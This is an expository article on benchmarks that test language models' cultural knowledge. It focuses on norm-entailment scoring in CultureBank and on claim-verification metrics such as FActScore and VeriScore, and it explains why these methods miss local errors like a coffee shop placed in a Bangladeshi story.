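# Norm-Entailment and Claim-Verification Tests of Cultural Knowledge in Language Models, and the Local Errors They Miss

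## What it means to test a model's cultural knowledge

Language models write stories, plans and advice for people in many countries, and researchers use automatic tests to score how well that writing reflects the culture it describes. Two tests are common for long answers. Norm entailment checks whether the answer as a whole implies a recorded custom of that culture. Claim verification splits the answer into short statements and searches Wikipedia or the web for evidence for each one.

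A local reader can object to a text even when every statement in it is true. *JuICE* (2026), a study of the errors that native speakers find in model-written text, describes a story set in Bangladesh that places its character at a coffee shop. Bangladesh has coffee shops, so the detail isn't false. But a Bangladeshi reader would expect a roadside tea stall, a *tong er dokan*, and the coffee shop seems to belong in a story about another country.

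To catch this fault, a grader has to know what is usual in such a scene, which is different from knowing what exists in the country. The complaint also concerns two words in a text that may run to several hundred. Part of the problem is something the story leaves out, so a checker could have an encyclopedia article on Bangladeshi tea stalls and still find no sentence in the story to compare it with.

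### From quiz questions to free text

Earlier tests avoided these difficulties by asking for answers that a program could mark. For *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024), native speakers wrote 500 question templates about food, sports, family, education, holidays and work, such as which snack preschool children commonly eat. At least five people from each of 16 countries or regions then answered the questions, giving up to three short answers each. A model's short answer counts as correct if any of those people gave it, after software removes differences in inflection and accent. In the multiple-choice version, the wrong options are answers from other countries. Across the models tested, short answers were correct 79.22% of the time for questions about the United States in English and 12.18% of the time for questions about Ethiopia in Amharic.

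Myung and colleagues surveyed people because everyday knowledge of this kind rarely appears in written sources. Their respondents did not always agree, and the most popular answer to a question received an average of 3.16 votes out of five. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) has 1,696 questions covering 45 regions. Some of these also have more than one right answer, such as which utensils Chinese people usually use, and models often got them wrong.

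Multiple-choice questions have since become much less useful for separating good systems from better ones. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) opened an extended BLEnD to competing teams, and the best multiple-choice system scored 97.47% across 30 locales. Short-answer questions looked much harder, with the top-ranked system averaging 59.5% on the new data, but some of that difficulty came from the marking. The organisers required matching words because answers with similar meanings can still be wrong, as when a system answers "cake" to a breakfast question whose correct answer is "croissant". When one team had people re-mark its Persian answers, its score rose by 18 percentage points. Scores on the older questions, by contrast, may be too high. BLEnD has been public since 2024, some entries were perfect in certain locales, and the organisers suspect that some models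 had trained on it.

A high multiple-choice score is also weak evidence of what a model can produce unaided. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) gave models the same 59 questions with and without answer options. GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time and gave a fully correct explanation 2.3% of the time. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 97.2% and 26.0%. The models are old, a single linguist marked the explanations, and a fully correct explanation is harder to give than a right choice from four options. The exact size of the gap is therefore doubtful, but it seems too large for strict marking to explain.

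Bhatt and Diaz (2024), in *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models*, distinguish intrinsic tests, which measure knowledge in isolation, from extrinsic tests, which measure it in tasks that users bring to a model. They had six models write children's stories and explain school topics for readers of 193 nationalities, changing only the nationality in the prompt. The vocabulary changed with the nationality. For example, "temple" and "peacock" were among the words most typical of one model's Indian stories. But countries with similar values in international surveys received texts that were only weakly similar, and Bhatt and Diaz concluded that intrinsic and extrinsic measures do not correlate. That is a broad conclusion to draw from comparing word overlap with survey scores. Their word counts also don't show whether a word like "peacock" fits the scene in which it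 appears.

*Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha et al., 2025) objects to the "trivia-centered paradigm", which treats culture as a stock of isolated facts. In Korea, for instance, an email to a superior often opens with a remark about the season or the weather. A quiz on Korean holidays would not show whether a model writes such an email properly. Closed questions remain useful for testing facts, and newer benchmarks still rely on them. One of these, *MSQA* (2026), lists open-ended explanation and culturally sensitive framing among the skills it does not measure.

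### Grading without an answer key

A story has no single correct version. Two stories about a morning in Dhaka can both be culturally accurate without sharing a sentence, while a third is accurate except for one phrase near the beginning and another near the end. Comparing each story with a reference answer makes legitimate variation look like error, and giving each story a single overall mark doesn't show where the errors are.

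Native readers can find cultural errors, but their reviews are slow and expensive. Most projects therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output or finds faults in it. The judge needs a specific question, which differs between norm-entailment and claim-verification tests.

A norm is a shared expectation about what people in a group do or ought to do. Researchers store norms as cultural descriptors, which are short structured statements such as "people in Japan do not tip". One text entails another if a reader who accepts the first would ordinarily accept the second. Suppose a model tells a visitor to Tokyo to pay exactly the amount on the bill because diners there leave nothing extra for the staff. That advice entails the descriptor about tipping without repeating its words. In the version of norm entailment from the CultureBank dataset, the judge gives one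 verdict on whether the entire answer entails the descriptor.

Claim verification extracts short statements, called atomic claims, from a longer text and has a judge check each one separately. The CaLMQA benchmark applied this method to cultural questions. For example, a sentence about a grandmother frying hilsa for the Bengali New Year might yield the claim that Bangladeshis eat hilsa at that festival.

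Researchers judge a probe by comparing its output with the faults that people found. The most detailed record of those faults is a set of error spans, the exact words that readers mark as wrong. In the Bangladeshi story, the span would be "coffee shop" or the phrase around it.

Three numbers summarise such a comparison. Suppose native readers mark 10 error spans in a story and a test flags 8 passages, 4 of which match the readers' marks.

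- Precision is the share of flagged items that are real errors: 4/8 = 0.50.
- Recall is the share of real errors that the test flags: 4/10 = 0.40.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × (0.50 × 0.40) / (0.50 + 0.40) ≈ 0.44.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a test cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. Suppose the story has 50 sentences and the 10 errors fall in 10 different ones. A test that flags all 50 has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.20, so its F1 is 0.33, while an ordinary average would be 0.60.

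All three numbers are calculated by treating the readers' marks as correct, so an error that the test finds but the readers overlook counts as a false alarm. Oh and colleagues similarly argue that accuracy and F1 rely on a single correct answer and penalise culturally acceptable variation.

### Thin and thick

Anthropology's distinction between thin and thick description applies to the tea-stall problem. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used the example of a wink. A thin description records that someone closed one eye, while a thick description explains what the movement meant, since the same movement can be a conspiratorial signal, a flirtation, a parody of another person's wink or a rehearsal for one.

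The anthropologist Clifford Geertz built a method on this distinction in the 1970s. He regarded culture as "webs of significance" that people spin, and the anthropologist's job as interpreting them. *Culture in the Code* (2026) describes one of his best-known cases, the Balinese cockfight. The betting looks irrational if an observer counts only the money, but it makes sense once the observer understands what the contest means to the participants. According to *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025), a description is thick to the extent that it supplies the context needed to locate a particular meaning, so a long and detailed inventory can still be thin.

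Most cultural benchmarks are thin by this standard. In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) sorted 20 of them by the idea of culture behind each and found that most treat culture as a body of facts or a set of attitudes that a survey can capture. They place CulturalBench and BLEnD among those that treat it as facts, although they also list BLEnD among those that treat it as something people enact in context.

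Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, turned Geertz's idea into a proposal for testing AI. They worked with 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. Each participant wrote prompts about their own culture, commented alone on the images a model generated from them, and then joined a four-hour group workshop. The researchers deliberately left "good representation" undefined and used the comments and discussions to identify five dimensions on which participants judged the images.

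| Dimension | What participants objected to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | An object that differs from its real counterpart | Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower in the wrong form |
| Missingness | The absence of things they expected to see | No beaches in images of an island |
| Specificity | Details that belong to another group or region | Dress in a Pakistani scene that looked Arab |
| Coherence | Elements or behaviour that do not go together | People boating at a Sikh temple |
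| Connotation | What the picture implies about people | Beards on all the Pakistani men |

Only incorrectness is easy to settle by looking something up. The rest call for knowledge that people gain from living in a place and often cannot state, which makes it hard to turn into a marking scheme. Asked why an image was wrong, some participants could only say that there was "a vibe". Participants also disagreed with each other, for instance over whether images of Pakistani women in traditional dress were faithful or merely old-fashioned. Qadri and colleagues want thick evaluation to be used alongside thin evaluation, which suits physical facts well.

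Their evidence concerns images and South Asia. *JuICE* applies the five dimensions to text and to other countries, which is plausible but goes beyond that evidence. In text, the distinction gives two kinds of error. A thin error is a surface mistake that someone can look up, such as a false date or a misspelling. A thick error is a mistake of fit, connotation, scope, omission or tone, which a reader can see only by interpreting the passage.

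The coffee shop is a thick error. It could be classified as cultural incoherence, in which real elements of a culture appear in a combination that local people find unnatural, or as cultural missingness, the absence of context that a local reader considers essential. The choice depends on whether the coffee shop or the lack of a tea stall bothers the reader more.

### Two senses of "local"

The word "local" has two meanings in this field that are easy to confuse. An error can be local because it occurs in particular words of a text, or because people who live in the place can see it and outsiders tend not to.

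An error can be local because it sits in a particular place, such as a single word, or because noticing it takes a resident's knowledge. A misspelled street name is local only in the first sense, since anyone with a map can find it. A Sri Lankan participant's complaint about missing beaches is local only in the second, since the beaches were missing across a whole series of images and no spot in any one of them was wrong. The coffee shop is local in both senses, which makes it a locally situated error. A test for such errors needs to examine individual words and phrases and draw on what residents know.

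It also matters which residents a study asks. One of the Indian participants in the workshops came from Kashmir, where Muslims are the majority. Images of women in hijabs might count as diversity elsewhere, but to her they looked like more of the dominant group. She wanted to see Muslim women without hijabs and non-Muslim women too. Another participant pointed out that the festival of Ganesh Chaturthi is a huge public event in Mumbai but may be a quiet family occasion further south. Studies such as BLEnD and *JuICE* mostly recruit by country, asking that annotators have spent at least half their lives there. That rule is workable, but someone who meets it can still be an outsider to the scene a text describes.

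## How norm entailment works

A norm-entailment test needs many recorded norms. BLEnD's organisers surveyed residents, which takes time and money. For *CultureBank*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) instead took norms from comments under social-media posts about culture shock. They wrote a question around each norm and used GPT-4 to judge models' answers.

They chose social media partly because, like a survey, it covers everyday habits. Comments also show people disagreeing, whereas earlier collections presented each norm as if everyone in a country followed it.

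### From comments to descriptors

Shi and colleagues started with 720,000 English comments on 34,000 TikTok posts from May 2019 to August 2023 that were tagged #culturaldifference or #cultureshock. In the paper's running example, a traveller in Japan leaves a tip as thanks and the owner gives it back.

Many comments are unrelated to culture ("cool post"), so a small classifier first filters them out. To train it, three student researchers labelled 280 comments, counting anything even slightly related to culture as cultural. The classifier was right on 79% of 100 held-out comments. Its precision for cultural comments was 0.69 and its recall was 0.78, so about three in ten of the comments it kept were unrelated to culture, and it missed more than a fifth of the cultural ones. About 400,000 comments remained after filtering.

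Llama-2-70B, a leading open model at the time, then read each comment and filled in a form with fields for the cultural group, the setting, the people involved, what they do and why. It could return an empty form for an irrelevant comment, so this step was another filter. For the traveller's comment, the group is Japan and the behaviour is "attempt to tip". The agreement field is 0 because, according to the comment, people there do not accept tips. Researchers checked 240 forms and found 82% accuracy across the fields.

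Clustering software may separate "Japanese people tip" from "Japanese people do not tip", although both concern the same norm. An optional step rewrites negative statements as positive ones and flips the agreement value, so that "do not give tips, agreement 1" becomes "give tips, agreement 0". The example command in the code repository for SALT-NLP's *CultureBank* skips this step. The traveller's comment is already in positive form, since the extractor recorded an attempt to tip.

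The software then groups similar forms, first by cultural group and then by behaviour, and discards any cluster with fewer than five comments. It reached 93% accuracy on a validation set that one researcher had clustered by hand, but Shi and colleagues had used the same set to choose its settings. Neighbouring clusters probably overlap a good deal, because the average silhouette score was 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean tighter and more widely separated clusters.

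A fine-tuned version of the open model Mixtral writes one summary for each cluster. Two student researchers rated these summaries 89.7% for fidelity to the comments and 96.6% for coherence. The summariser is instructed to keep only the dominant opinion when comments conflict. The agreement level still reflects dissent, because it is the average of the comments' 0s and 1s, rounded to one decimal place. If one of eight comments treats tipping in Japan as normal, the level is 1/8, which rounds to 0.1.

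In the final moderation step, automatic filters flag toxic text, personal information and words such as "alcohol", "legal" and "safety". Researchers then review the controversial items by hand and remove abuse, very personal experiences and very subjective opinions. The final TikTok collection has 11,754 descriptors for 730 cultural groups. A similar run on Reddit produced another 11,236 descriptors.

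Multiplying the percentages from these steps would not give an overall error rate, since each counts something different and later steps can remove earlier mistakes. A more informative measure comes from reviewers who checked 200 finished descriptors and found 98.5% well formatted, 93.3% traceable and 84.5% meaningful. "Traceable" means the reviewers could find enough related information online. They did not try to judge whether a descriptor was true, partly because they might not belong to the group it described. If the 84.5% holds for the 1,169 descriptors in the test set, about 180 are too generic to test much. Shi and colleagues give the example that Americans experience culture shock when they travel.

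The pipeline also doesn't check whether a commenter has lived in the culture. The person whose tip was returned, for example, was a visitor. The agreement level is therefore the share of commenters who agree, including some tourists, and may be far from the share of residents who would. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to post about what surprised them, which leaves ordinary habits underrepresented. Coverage is also uneven, and *JuICE* found only five how-to questions for Bangladesh when drawing from CultureBank.

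### From descriptors to questions

A language model next turns each form into a short paragraph that expresses the agreement level in words. The Japanese descriptor states that "it is customary for customers to attempt to tip service staff", but also that Japanese culture considers this rude or unnecessary, that staff may return the money, and that the practice is highly controversial. It describes tipping as both customary and rude, probably because the pipeline stores the norm against tipping as a positive behaviour with a low agreement level.

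Another fine-tuned Mixtral model invents a persona and a setting and writes a grounded question, which is a realistic user question for which a good answer should use the descriptor. For the descriptor that Icelandic parents let babies nap outdoors in the cold, the question comes from a newcomer to Reykjavik who worries about colleagues bringing small children to an outdoor event. A helpful reply would explain the Icelandic habit.

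GPT-4 scores each question for relevance to the descriptor and for subtlety, because the question is not supposed to give the norm away. If either score is too low, the generator tries again. The Japanese question seems to have passed despite its lack of subtlety. In it, a generous American tipper asks how to "navigate tipping in Japan" without causing offence. This wording reveals which norm to discuss, so the item is close to the quiz questions that the method was meant to improve on.

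Other questions have the opposite fault. One of the paper's diagrams pairs the descriptor that tipping is uncommon in Japanese restaurants with a backpacker's question about what subtle gesture says "thank you" there. A model could recommend a small bow and *gochisōsama deshita*, which diners say after a meal. This is good advice, but it doesn't entail the descriptor because it doesn't mention money.

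Human reviewers checked 50 questions and judged 43 of them (86%) to be correctly grounded. The 95% confidence interval is about 74% to 93%.

### The verdict and the score

The model under test receives only the question, with an instruction to answer from what it knows and not to make things up. GPT-4 then receives the answer and the descriptor, with a prompt to judge whether the answer entails the descriptor. It must reply "Yes" or "No", even when it is uncertain. The prompt doesn't define entailment, give examples or specify whose reading of the answer should count.

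Shi and colleagues do not count the Yes verdicts. They record the probability that GPT-4 assigns to the word "Yes" and average it over all the descriptors:

S(M) = (100 / N) × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)

Here S(M) is the score of model M, N is the number of descriptors, and pᵢ is the probability that the model answers "Yes" to question i.

Suppose a model tells the American traveller not to tip and warns that staff may hand the money back. The answer entails that staff refuse tips, but not that customers customarily try to leave them, which the descriptor also asserts. A strict judge would say No and a lenient one Yes, and nothing in the prompt favours either answer. If GPT-4 puts the probability of "Yes" at 0.7, the item adds 70/1,169, or about 0.06 points, to the model's score out of 100.

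A low probability is also ambiguous, because an answer should get a No whether it contradicts the norm (e.g. by telling the traveller to leave a 20% tip) or doesn't address it (e.g. by discussing only bowing).

### What the 2024 scores can separate

The models in the original test are now obsolete, so their scores are useful mainly for showing how finely the method can measure. Shi and colleagues also gave the same models a direct classification test, in which they had to judge whether most people in a group would agree with a described behaviour. The table shows the results of both tests.

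| Model | Direct test (macro F1) | Entailment score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 65.4 | 62.6 |
| GPT-4 | 58.9 | 66.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 44.6 | 65.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 41.5 | 66.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.6 | 64.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 34.4 | 62.5 |

GPT-3.5 ranked first on the direct test and second to last on entailment. Shi and colleagues prefer questions grounded in realistic situations partly because of such differences. They noticed that GPT-4 could correctly answer a direct question about a norm but still give generic advice to a user whose problem required applying that norm.

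Some of the disagreement, though, may come from faults in the direct test. It counts a behaviour as accepted only if its agreement level is above 0.5. The descriptor stating that tipping is not common or expected in Australia has an agreement level of exactly 0.5. Under this rule, the correct answer is that most Australians do not agree with it, so a model that knows Australian habits would lose the point.

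The entailment scores are much closer together, with all the models between 62.5 and 68.7. After fine-tuning on CultureBank, Llama-2-7B rose from 62.5 to 64.7, and the best version of Mixtral rose from 66.9 to 68.7.

A simple calculation shows how much of that could be chance. If each verdict is a plain yes or no and a model's true rate is 66%, the standard error over 1,169 items is

√(0.66 × 0.34 / 1,169) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 points.

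The 95% margin of error is about 2.7 points for one model and 3.8 points for the difference between two models, assuming their errors are independent. By this estimate, the test can separate the best model from the worst, but not most models ranked next to each other.

The real standard error should be smaller. Probabilities vary less than yes/no verdicts with the same average, and every model answered the same questions, so an unusually hard set would lower all the scores together. Shi and colleagues report that the gains of 2.2 points for Llama-2-7B and 1.8 points for Mixtral were significant at the 1% level. For the smaller gain, that requires a standard error of the difference of about 0.7 points, compared with nearly 2 under the simple assumptions. This is plausible if the two versions mostly succeed and fail on the same items.

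Smaller groups of items support much weaker conclusions. Only 70 test descriptors came from clusters of more than 50 comments. Scores on these ran from 69.7 to 75.8, but the yes/no standard error is about 5 points, so they do not reliably rank the models. All the models scored higher on these descriptors than on those with 20 comments or fewer, which suggests that widely discussed norms are easier. But the models' agreement adds little independent support, because they were all tested on the same 70 items.

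Ungrounded questions are a different problem because adding items would not remove them. If 14% of the test questions are ungrounded, that is about 164 questions, while the whole spread between the models is equivalent to about 72. The 14% comes from a small sample, so the true number of ungrounded questions could be anywhere from roughly 80 to 300.

The ranking still has some value. If every model fails the ungrounded items, the highest possible score is 86 and each gap between models shrinks by 14%, but the order stays the same. The order changes only if some models are more likely than others to mention the norm by accident. Long answers are more likely to do so, and Shi and colleagues observed that GPT-4 and similar models almost always gave long lists. Their own fine-tuned models wrote shorter answers and still scored higher, so length alone can't explain that result.

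Fine-tuning may explain more of it. In the second stage of training, Shi and colleagues chose questions where the original model had scored low on entailment and trained it on answers written with access to the descriptor. A model trained this way learns to include cultural details in its advice, which is useful, but it also learns the habit that the test rewards.

### What the human comparison supports

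To check the scores, two researchers compared answers from four pairs of models, using 50 examples per pair, without knowing which model had written which answer. The best Mixtral version beat the original Mixtral in 44% of comparisons and tied in 38%. Another fine-tuned Mixtral beat GPT-4 in 46% and tied in 38%. In the preprint, Shi and colleagues had reported the first result as 36% wins and 49% ties, so the size of that advantage is uncertain.

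The fine-tuned model beat its opponent in all four pairings, both in the raters' judgments and on entailment scores. Shi and colleagues conclude that the automatic evaluation "makes sense". But two methods that picked winners at random would agree on four independent pairings one time in 16. These pairings aren't independent, because the same few models appear in more than one.

The two raters had a kappa of 0.87, which is high. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The figure comes from the first 50 comparisons, which the raters used to align their standards before dividing the other 150 between them. Kappa also measures consistency, not accuracy, so two outsiders with the same mistaken idea of Japan would agree perfectly. Shi and colleagues write that people found it difficult to choose the more culturally aware answer,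 partly because they did not come from that culture.

The ratings would not test the entailment verdicts even if the raters were perfect. The raters chose the better of two answers based on readability, relevance and cultural awareness, and did not decide whether an answer entailed a descriptor.

A judge can also rank models correctly while misjudging many individual answers. Suppose 60% of model A's answers and 50% of model B's truly entail the norm. The judge labels 80% of the answers that entail the norm Yes, along with 30% of those that don't.

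- Model A scores 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.60.
- Model B scores 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.55.

The judge correctly ranks A above B, yet 24% of its verdicts on A and 25% of its verdicts on B are wrong. Averaging over many items preserves the ranking as long as the judge treats both models alike, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular answer is sound.

### Checking single verdicts

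Testing the judge's verdicts requires people to label the same pairs of text and norm that the judge sees. *NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola et al., 2025) comes close to this with 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. In one, Michael eats everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed it. The model has to say whether his behaviour was acceptable, unacceptable or neither. The Egyptian norm is to leave a little food as a sign of abundance, so the correct answer for Egypt is "unacceptable".

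The stories contain no place names. Rao and colleagues supply the context separately, as a country alone, a country and a general value such as respect for the host's effort, or the exact rule. Given the exact rule, a model needs no knowledge of Egypt and only has to compare the story with the rule, much as an entailment judge does. In this setting, the best models were right less than 82% of the time, while people exceeded 95%. Given only the country and a value, models fell below 60%, while people stayed above 90%.

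Models also recognised acceptable behaviour more readily than violations. Rao and colleagues suspect that the models tend to agree with whatever the text presents. A model used as a judge would then answer Yes too often, which would raise every score.

GPT-4 did much better on another part of the same project, where Rao and colleagues used it to check whether each rule followed from their source, a reference work called the Cultural Atlas. Its verdicts matched those of two graduate students on all 144 sampled items. Comparing a rule with a list of norms therefore seems much easier than deciding what a rule implies about someone's conduct in a story. Judging a model's long reply to a user seeking advice seems more like the harder task.

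*CultureForest* (2026) has the most direct evidence of judge accuracy, since its human annotators labelled models' answers. It has 5,378 questions about 53 countries and regions, each built on three norms from the Cultural Atlas. A judge model labels an answer against one norm at a time as "satisfy", "violate" or "neutral". As judges, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-Plus matched the human labels on 74% to 85% of answers from six large models, but on 56% to 61% of answers from a very small model.

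Roughly one verdict in five was therefore wrong, even on fluent answers. Newer judges may be more accurate, and choosing among three labels is harder than choosing between two. Some of the errors may also come from where annotators draw the line between "satisfy" and "neutral". A small classifier trained on the annotators' labels reached 81% to 86% on answers from models excluded from its training data. It is unlikely to encode more world knowledge than GPT-5.2, so it had probably learned the annotators' conventions.

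The neutral label distinguishes answers that don't mention a norm from answers that contradict it. For norms that people should never break, the classifier labeled GPT-5.2's answers 66.0% satisfy, 33.5% neutral and 0.5% violate. Other large models showed a similar pattern. If this pattern also holds for CultureBank, nearly all the points lost there come from norms the answer doesn't mention, rather than from advice that contradicts them.

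*CultureForest* interprets the neutral answers as excessive caution, but some probably just stick to the question. For example, one question asks how a young Afghan man should greet his female cousin at a family gathering without using words. Its three norms are to use the right hand, to avoid physical contact in front of people one doesn't know well, and never to wink at someone of the opposite sex. Advice to place the right hand on the chest and smile from a distance seems good, but it gives no clear evidence about winking. Under the judge's instructions, this answer would be neutral on that norm, and the scoring formula subtracts points for neutral answers.

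The judge in *The Culture Within* (2026) identifies the main recommendation in a response, then labels it aligned, partially aligned or misaligned with the norm. A response with no usable answer counts as partially aligned, and sensible remarks about individual variation do not lower the rating.

*CCBENCH* (2026) deals with people who depart from their culture's norms. It poses health questions from invented users, some of whom follow a custom and some of whom avoid it, and GPT-5.2 writes a checklist for each. An answer that recommends the custom to everyone would score well with users who follow it and badly with those who avoid it. CultureBank's judge receives only the answer and the descriptor, so it cannot penalise advice that ignores what the user wants.

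Human annotators in that study agreed with each other 74% of the time, and the automatic evaluator agreed with them 64% and 62% of the time. *CCBENCH* seems too generous in calling its scoring a "robust proxy" for human judgment. The evaluator's agreement with the annotators is at least ten percentage points lower than their agreement with each other, which is itself modest, and some of the raw agreement would occur by chance.

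### Entailment depends on the reader

All these checks assume that each pair of texts has one correct label. Huang and Yang (2023), in *Culturally Aware Natural Language Inference*, tested that assumption by giving the same pairs to annotators in the United States and India. Their dataset, CALI, has 900 short passages with three possible conclusions each. Annotators rated how likely each conclusion was to be true, given the passage and their own cultural context.

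In one passage, a customer leaves a waiter a tip, and the proposed conclusion is that the service was excellent and the customer satisfied. A tip is good evidence of satisfaction where tipping is optional, but very weak evidence where almost everyone tips. Another passage advises washing "your hand and the spoon, as you eat the rice dish with it". American readers tend to take "it" to mean the spoon, while Indian readers can take it to mean the hand.

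About 30% of the pairs that Huang and Yang analysed received different labels from the two groups, with at least one group choosing "entail" or "contradict". This does not estimate how often Americans and Indians disagree in general, because Huang and Yang looked for customs that differ between the countries, although they included some shared ones for comparison. They also left out pairs on which neither group reached 75% internal agreement. Their annotators were 125 online workers in the United States and only 35 in India.

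People within each country disagreed too. For the "entail" label, kappa was 0.58 among the Americans and 0.51 among the Indians. Huang and Yang expected this because they asked what a passage suggests in context, which is looser than strict logical entailment. The same looseness affects CultureBank's judge. If an answer includes a warning that a Japanese waiter may return a tip, one reader might infer that tipping is rude, while another might think the waiter is being modest and offer the tip again.

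Shi and colleagues used CALI to test their models, and they also report results for GPT-4, their judge. GPT-4 had an F1 of 80 on the American labels when prompted to think like someone living in the United States, and 72 on the Indian labels when prompted to think like someone living in India. CultureBank's entailment prompt contains no such instruction, so GPT-4 applies whatever reading it defaults to.

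Human labels can also leave out how local people would read an answer. *CultureForest* told its annotators to rely strictly on the written norm and not on their own knowledge. This makes the labels more consistent and fairly tests whether a judge can apply a norm. It cannot show whether someone from the country would accept the answer, so *JuICE* compares entailment verdicts with native speakers' own objections.

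## How claim verification works

Claim verification checks each point in a model's answer against evidence. It can therefore score answers on any documented subject, while a norm-entailment test can only cover norms that someone has already collected. Researchers developed claim verification to catch factual errors, mostly in English prose about people and events, and its rules still suit that kind of text best.

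### Biographies checked against Wikipedia

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) sets out the basic procedure. The researchers asked models for biographies of named people and broke each biography into atomic claims, which they call atomic facts. Whole sentences were too coarse to check because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

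The next step compares each atomic fact with a chosen source, in this case English Wikipedia. Min and colleagues ask whether the source supports a fact, which is a narrower question than whether the fact is true. The score for a response y is its factual precision:

f(y) = (atomic facts in y that the source supports) / (all atomic facts in y)

A biography with 30 atomic facts, 21 of them supported, scores 21/30 = 0.70. A model's FActScore is its average score over the prompts it answers, so refusals don't lower it.

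*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, restates the formula's three assumptions, which are that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a given fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict or repeat itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they meet these conditions fairly well. They warn against using the score where facts are nuanced, open-ended or debatable, as they are in much writing about culture.

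The first scores came from people. Freelancers corrected lists of atomic facts drafted by a model, and other freelancers labelled each fact. In a sample where two freelancers labelled each fact, they agreed 88% to 96% of the time, depending on which model had written the biographies. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before answering, scored 71.5%.

Min and colleagues then examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts. Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. Another seven were missing from pages that should have mentioned them, such as a film on an actress's page. Five were subjective remarks, three were annotators' mistakes, one was irrelevant, and in one case Wikipedia was wrong. Counting a claim as an error because the page omits it is reasonable when the page lists an actress's notable films, but much less reasonable when the page is about a village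 festival, where a true detail may be missing because nobody has added it.

Labelling cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. A model extracts the atomic facts, a search program retrieves Wikipedia passages, and a second model reads the passages and a fact and answers "True or False?". They report an error rate below 2%. This is the gap between the automatic and human average scores, which can be small even when many individual verdicts are wrong. Labelling InstructGPT's facts at random gives an error of only 7.5 points by this measure, because the true score is near 50%. The reported figure also depends on picking the right setup for each model being tested. One setup came within 0.4 points of the human score for ChatGPT but was off by 9.9 points for PerplexityAI.

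### Which sentences yield claims

A biography is nearly all factual statements, but an answer to an open question also contains advice, comparisons and opinions. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) checks claims against Google Search instead of Wikipedia, but it still extracts almost everything in an answer as a claim. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) illustrate the problem in *VERISCORE* with a child-friendly explanation of why beetroot is red. SAFE extracts the claim that the pigment betacyanin "is like a superhero cape". No search result will support that, so the model loses credit for a harmless simile.

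VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which Song and colleagues define as statements of a single event or state that a reliable outside source can confirm. Each claim must include the details, such as time and place, that a reader needs to identify what it refers to. The definition excludes personal experiences, opinions, hypotheticals, suggestions, advice and instructions, and the extractor also skips fiction. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster metric built on VeriScore, starts from the same definition.

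The extractor processes a response one sentence at a time. Its input also includes up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, plus the user's question if there is one. This context lets it replace pronouns with names. FActScore's extractor had produced claims such as "His notable film credits include *The Game*", which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is.

Song and colleagues counted how many claims the extractor found in GPT-4's responses to different kinds of prompt.

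| Kind of text | Verifiable claims per sentence |
|---|---|
| Continuations of non-fiction books | 2.31 |
| Biographies | 2.08 |
| Simple explanations for lay readers | 1.71 |
| General chatbot conversations | 0.92 |
| Stories | 0.03 |

The stories averaged 34 sentences, so a typical story yielded about one claim. Song and colleagues treat this as evidence that the extractor works, which is right for measuring factual accuracy but leaves a serious gap in measuring cultural knowledge. The sentence that puts a Bangladeshi character in a coffee shop is fiction, so the standard extractor should extract no claims from it. *JuICE* adapted the extraction step before using the method on its own texts.

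The same rule excludes advice phrased as an instruction, such as "Don't leave a tip in Japan," but allows the verifiable claim "Restaurants in Japan do not expect tips." If the extractor follows its definition, a model that knows the custom gets credit only when it states the custom as a claim, and a model that gets the custom wrong is not penalized when it phrases the error as an instruction.

Three people checked the extractor by comparing its claims with SAFE's for 120 texts of eight kinds and choosing the list that better covered the verifiable content. They preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgments. They objected that SAFE's lists included opinions and trivial claims ("3.2 is a number") and split single statements into several overlapping ones. The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAFE, because Song and colleagues left out its final relevance check to save time and money. They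 had found that this check also discarded verifiable claims, so including it might not have helped much. The comparison also doesn't show how many verifiable claims the preferred list missed.

### How a claim passes or fails

VeriScore searches Google using the claim itself as the query and keeps up to ten results, each consisting of a title, a link and the snippet that Google displays. The verifier, another language model, reads these results but doesn't open the pages.

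A claim counts as supported only if the results support every part of it and contradict none. It is contradicted if some result goes against any part. It is inconclusive if the results don't address some part or disagree about it. Three annotators applied these rules to 320 claims.

| Label | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive, part of the claim not addressed | 128 | 40% |
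| Inconclusive, results disagree | 7 | 2.2% |

Song and colleagues explain in their preprint that they merged the last three rows into a single "unsupported" category because contradictions were so rare. This simplifies scoring but changes what a low score means. Of the 144 claims in the merged category, 9 had clear evidence against them. For most of the others, the snippets didn't cover the point.

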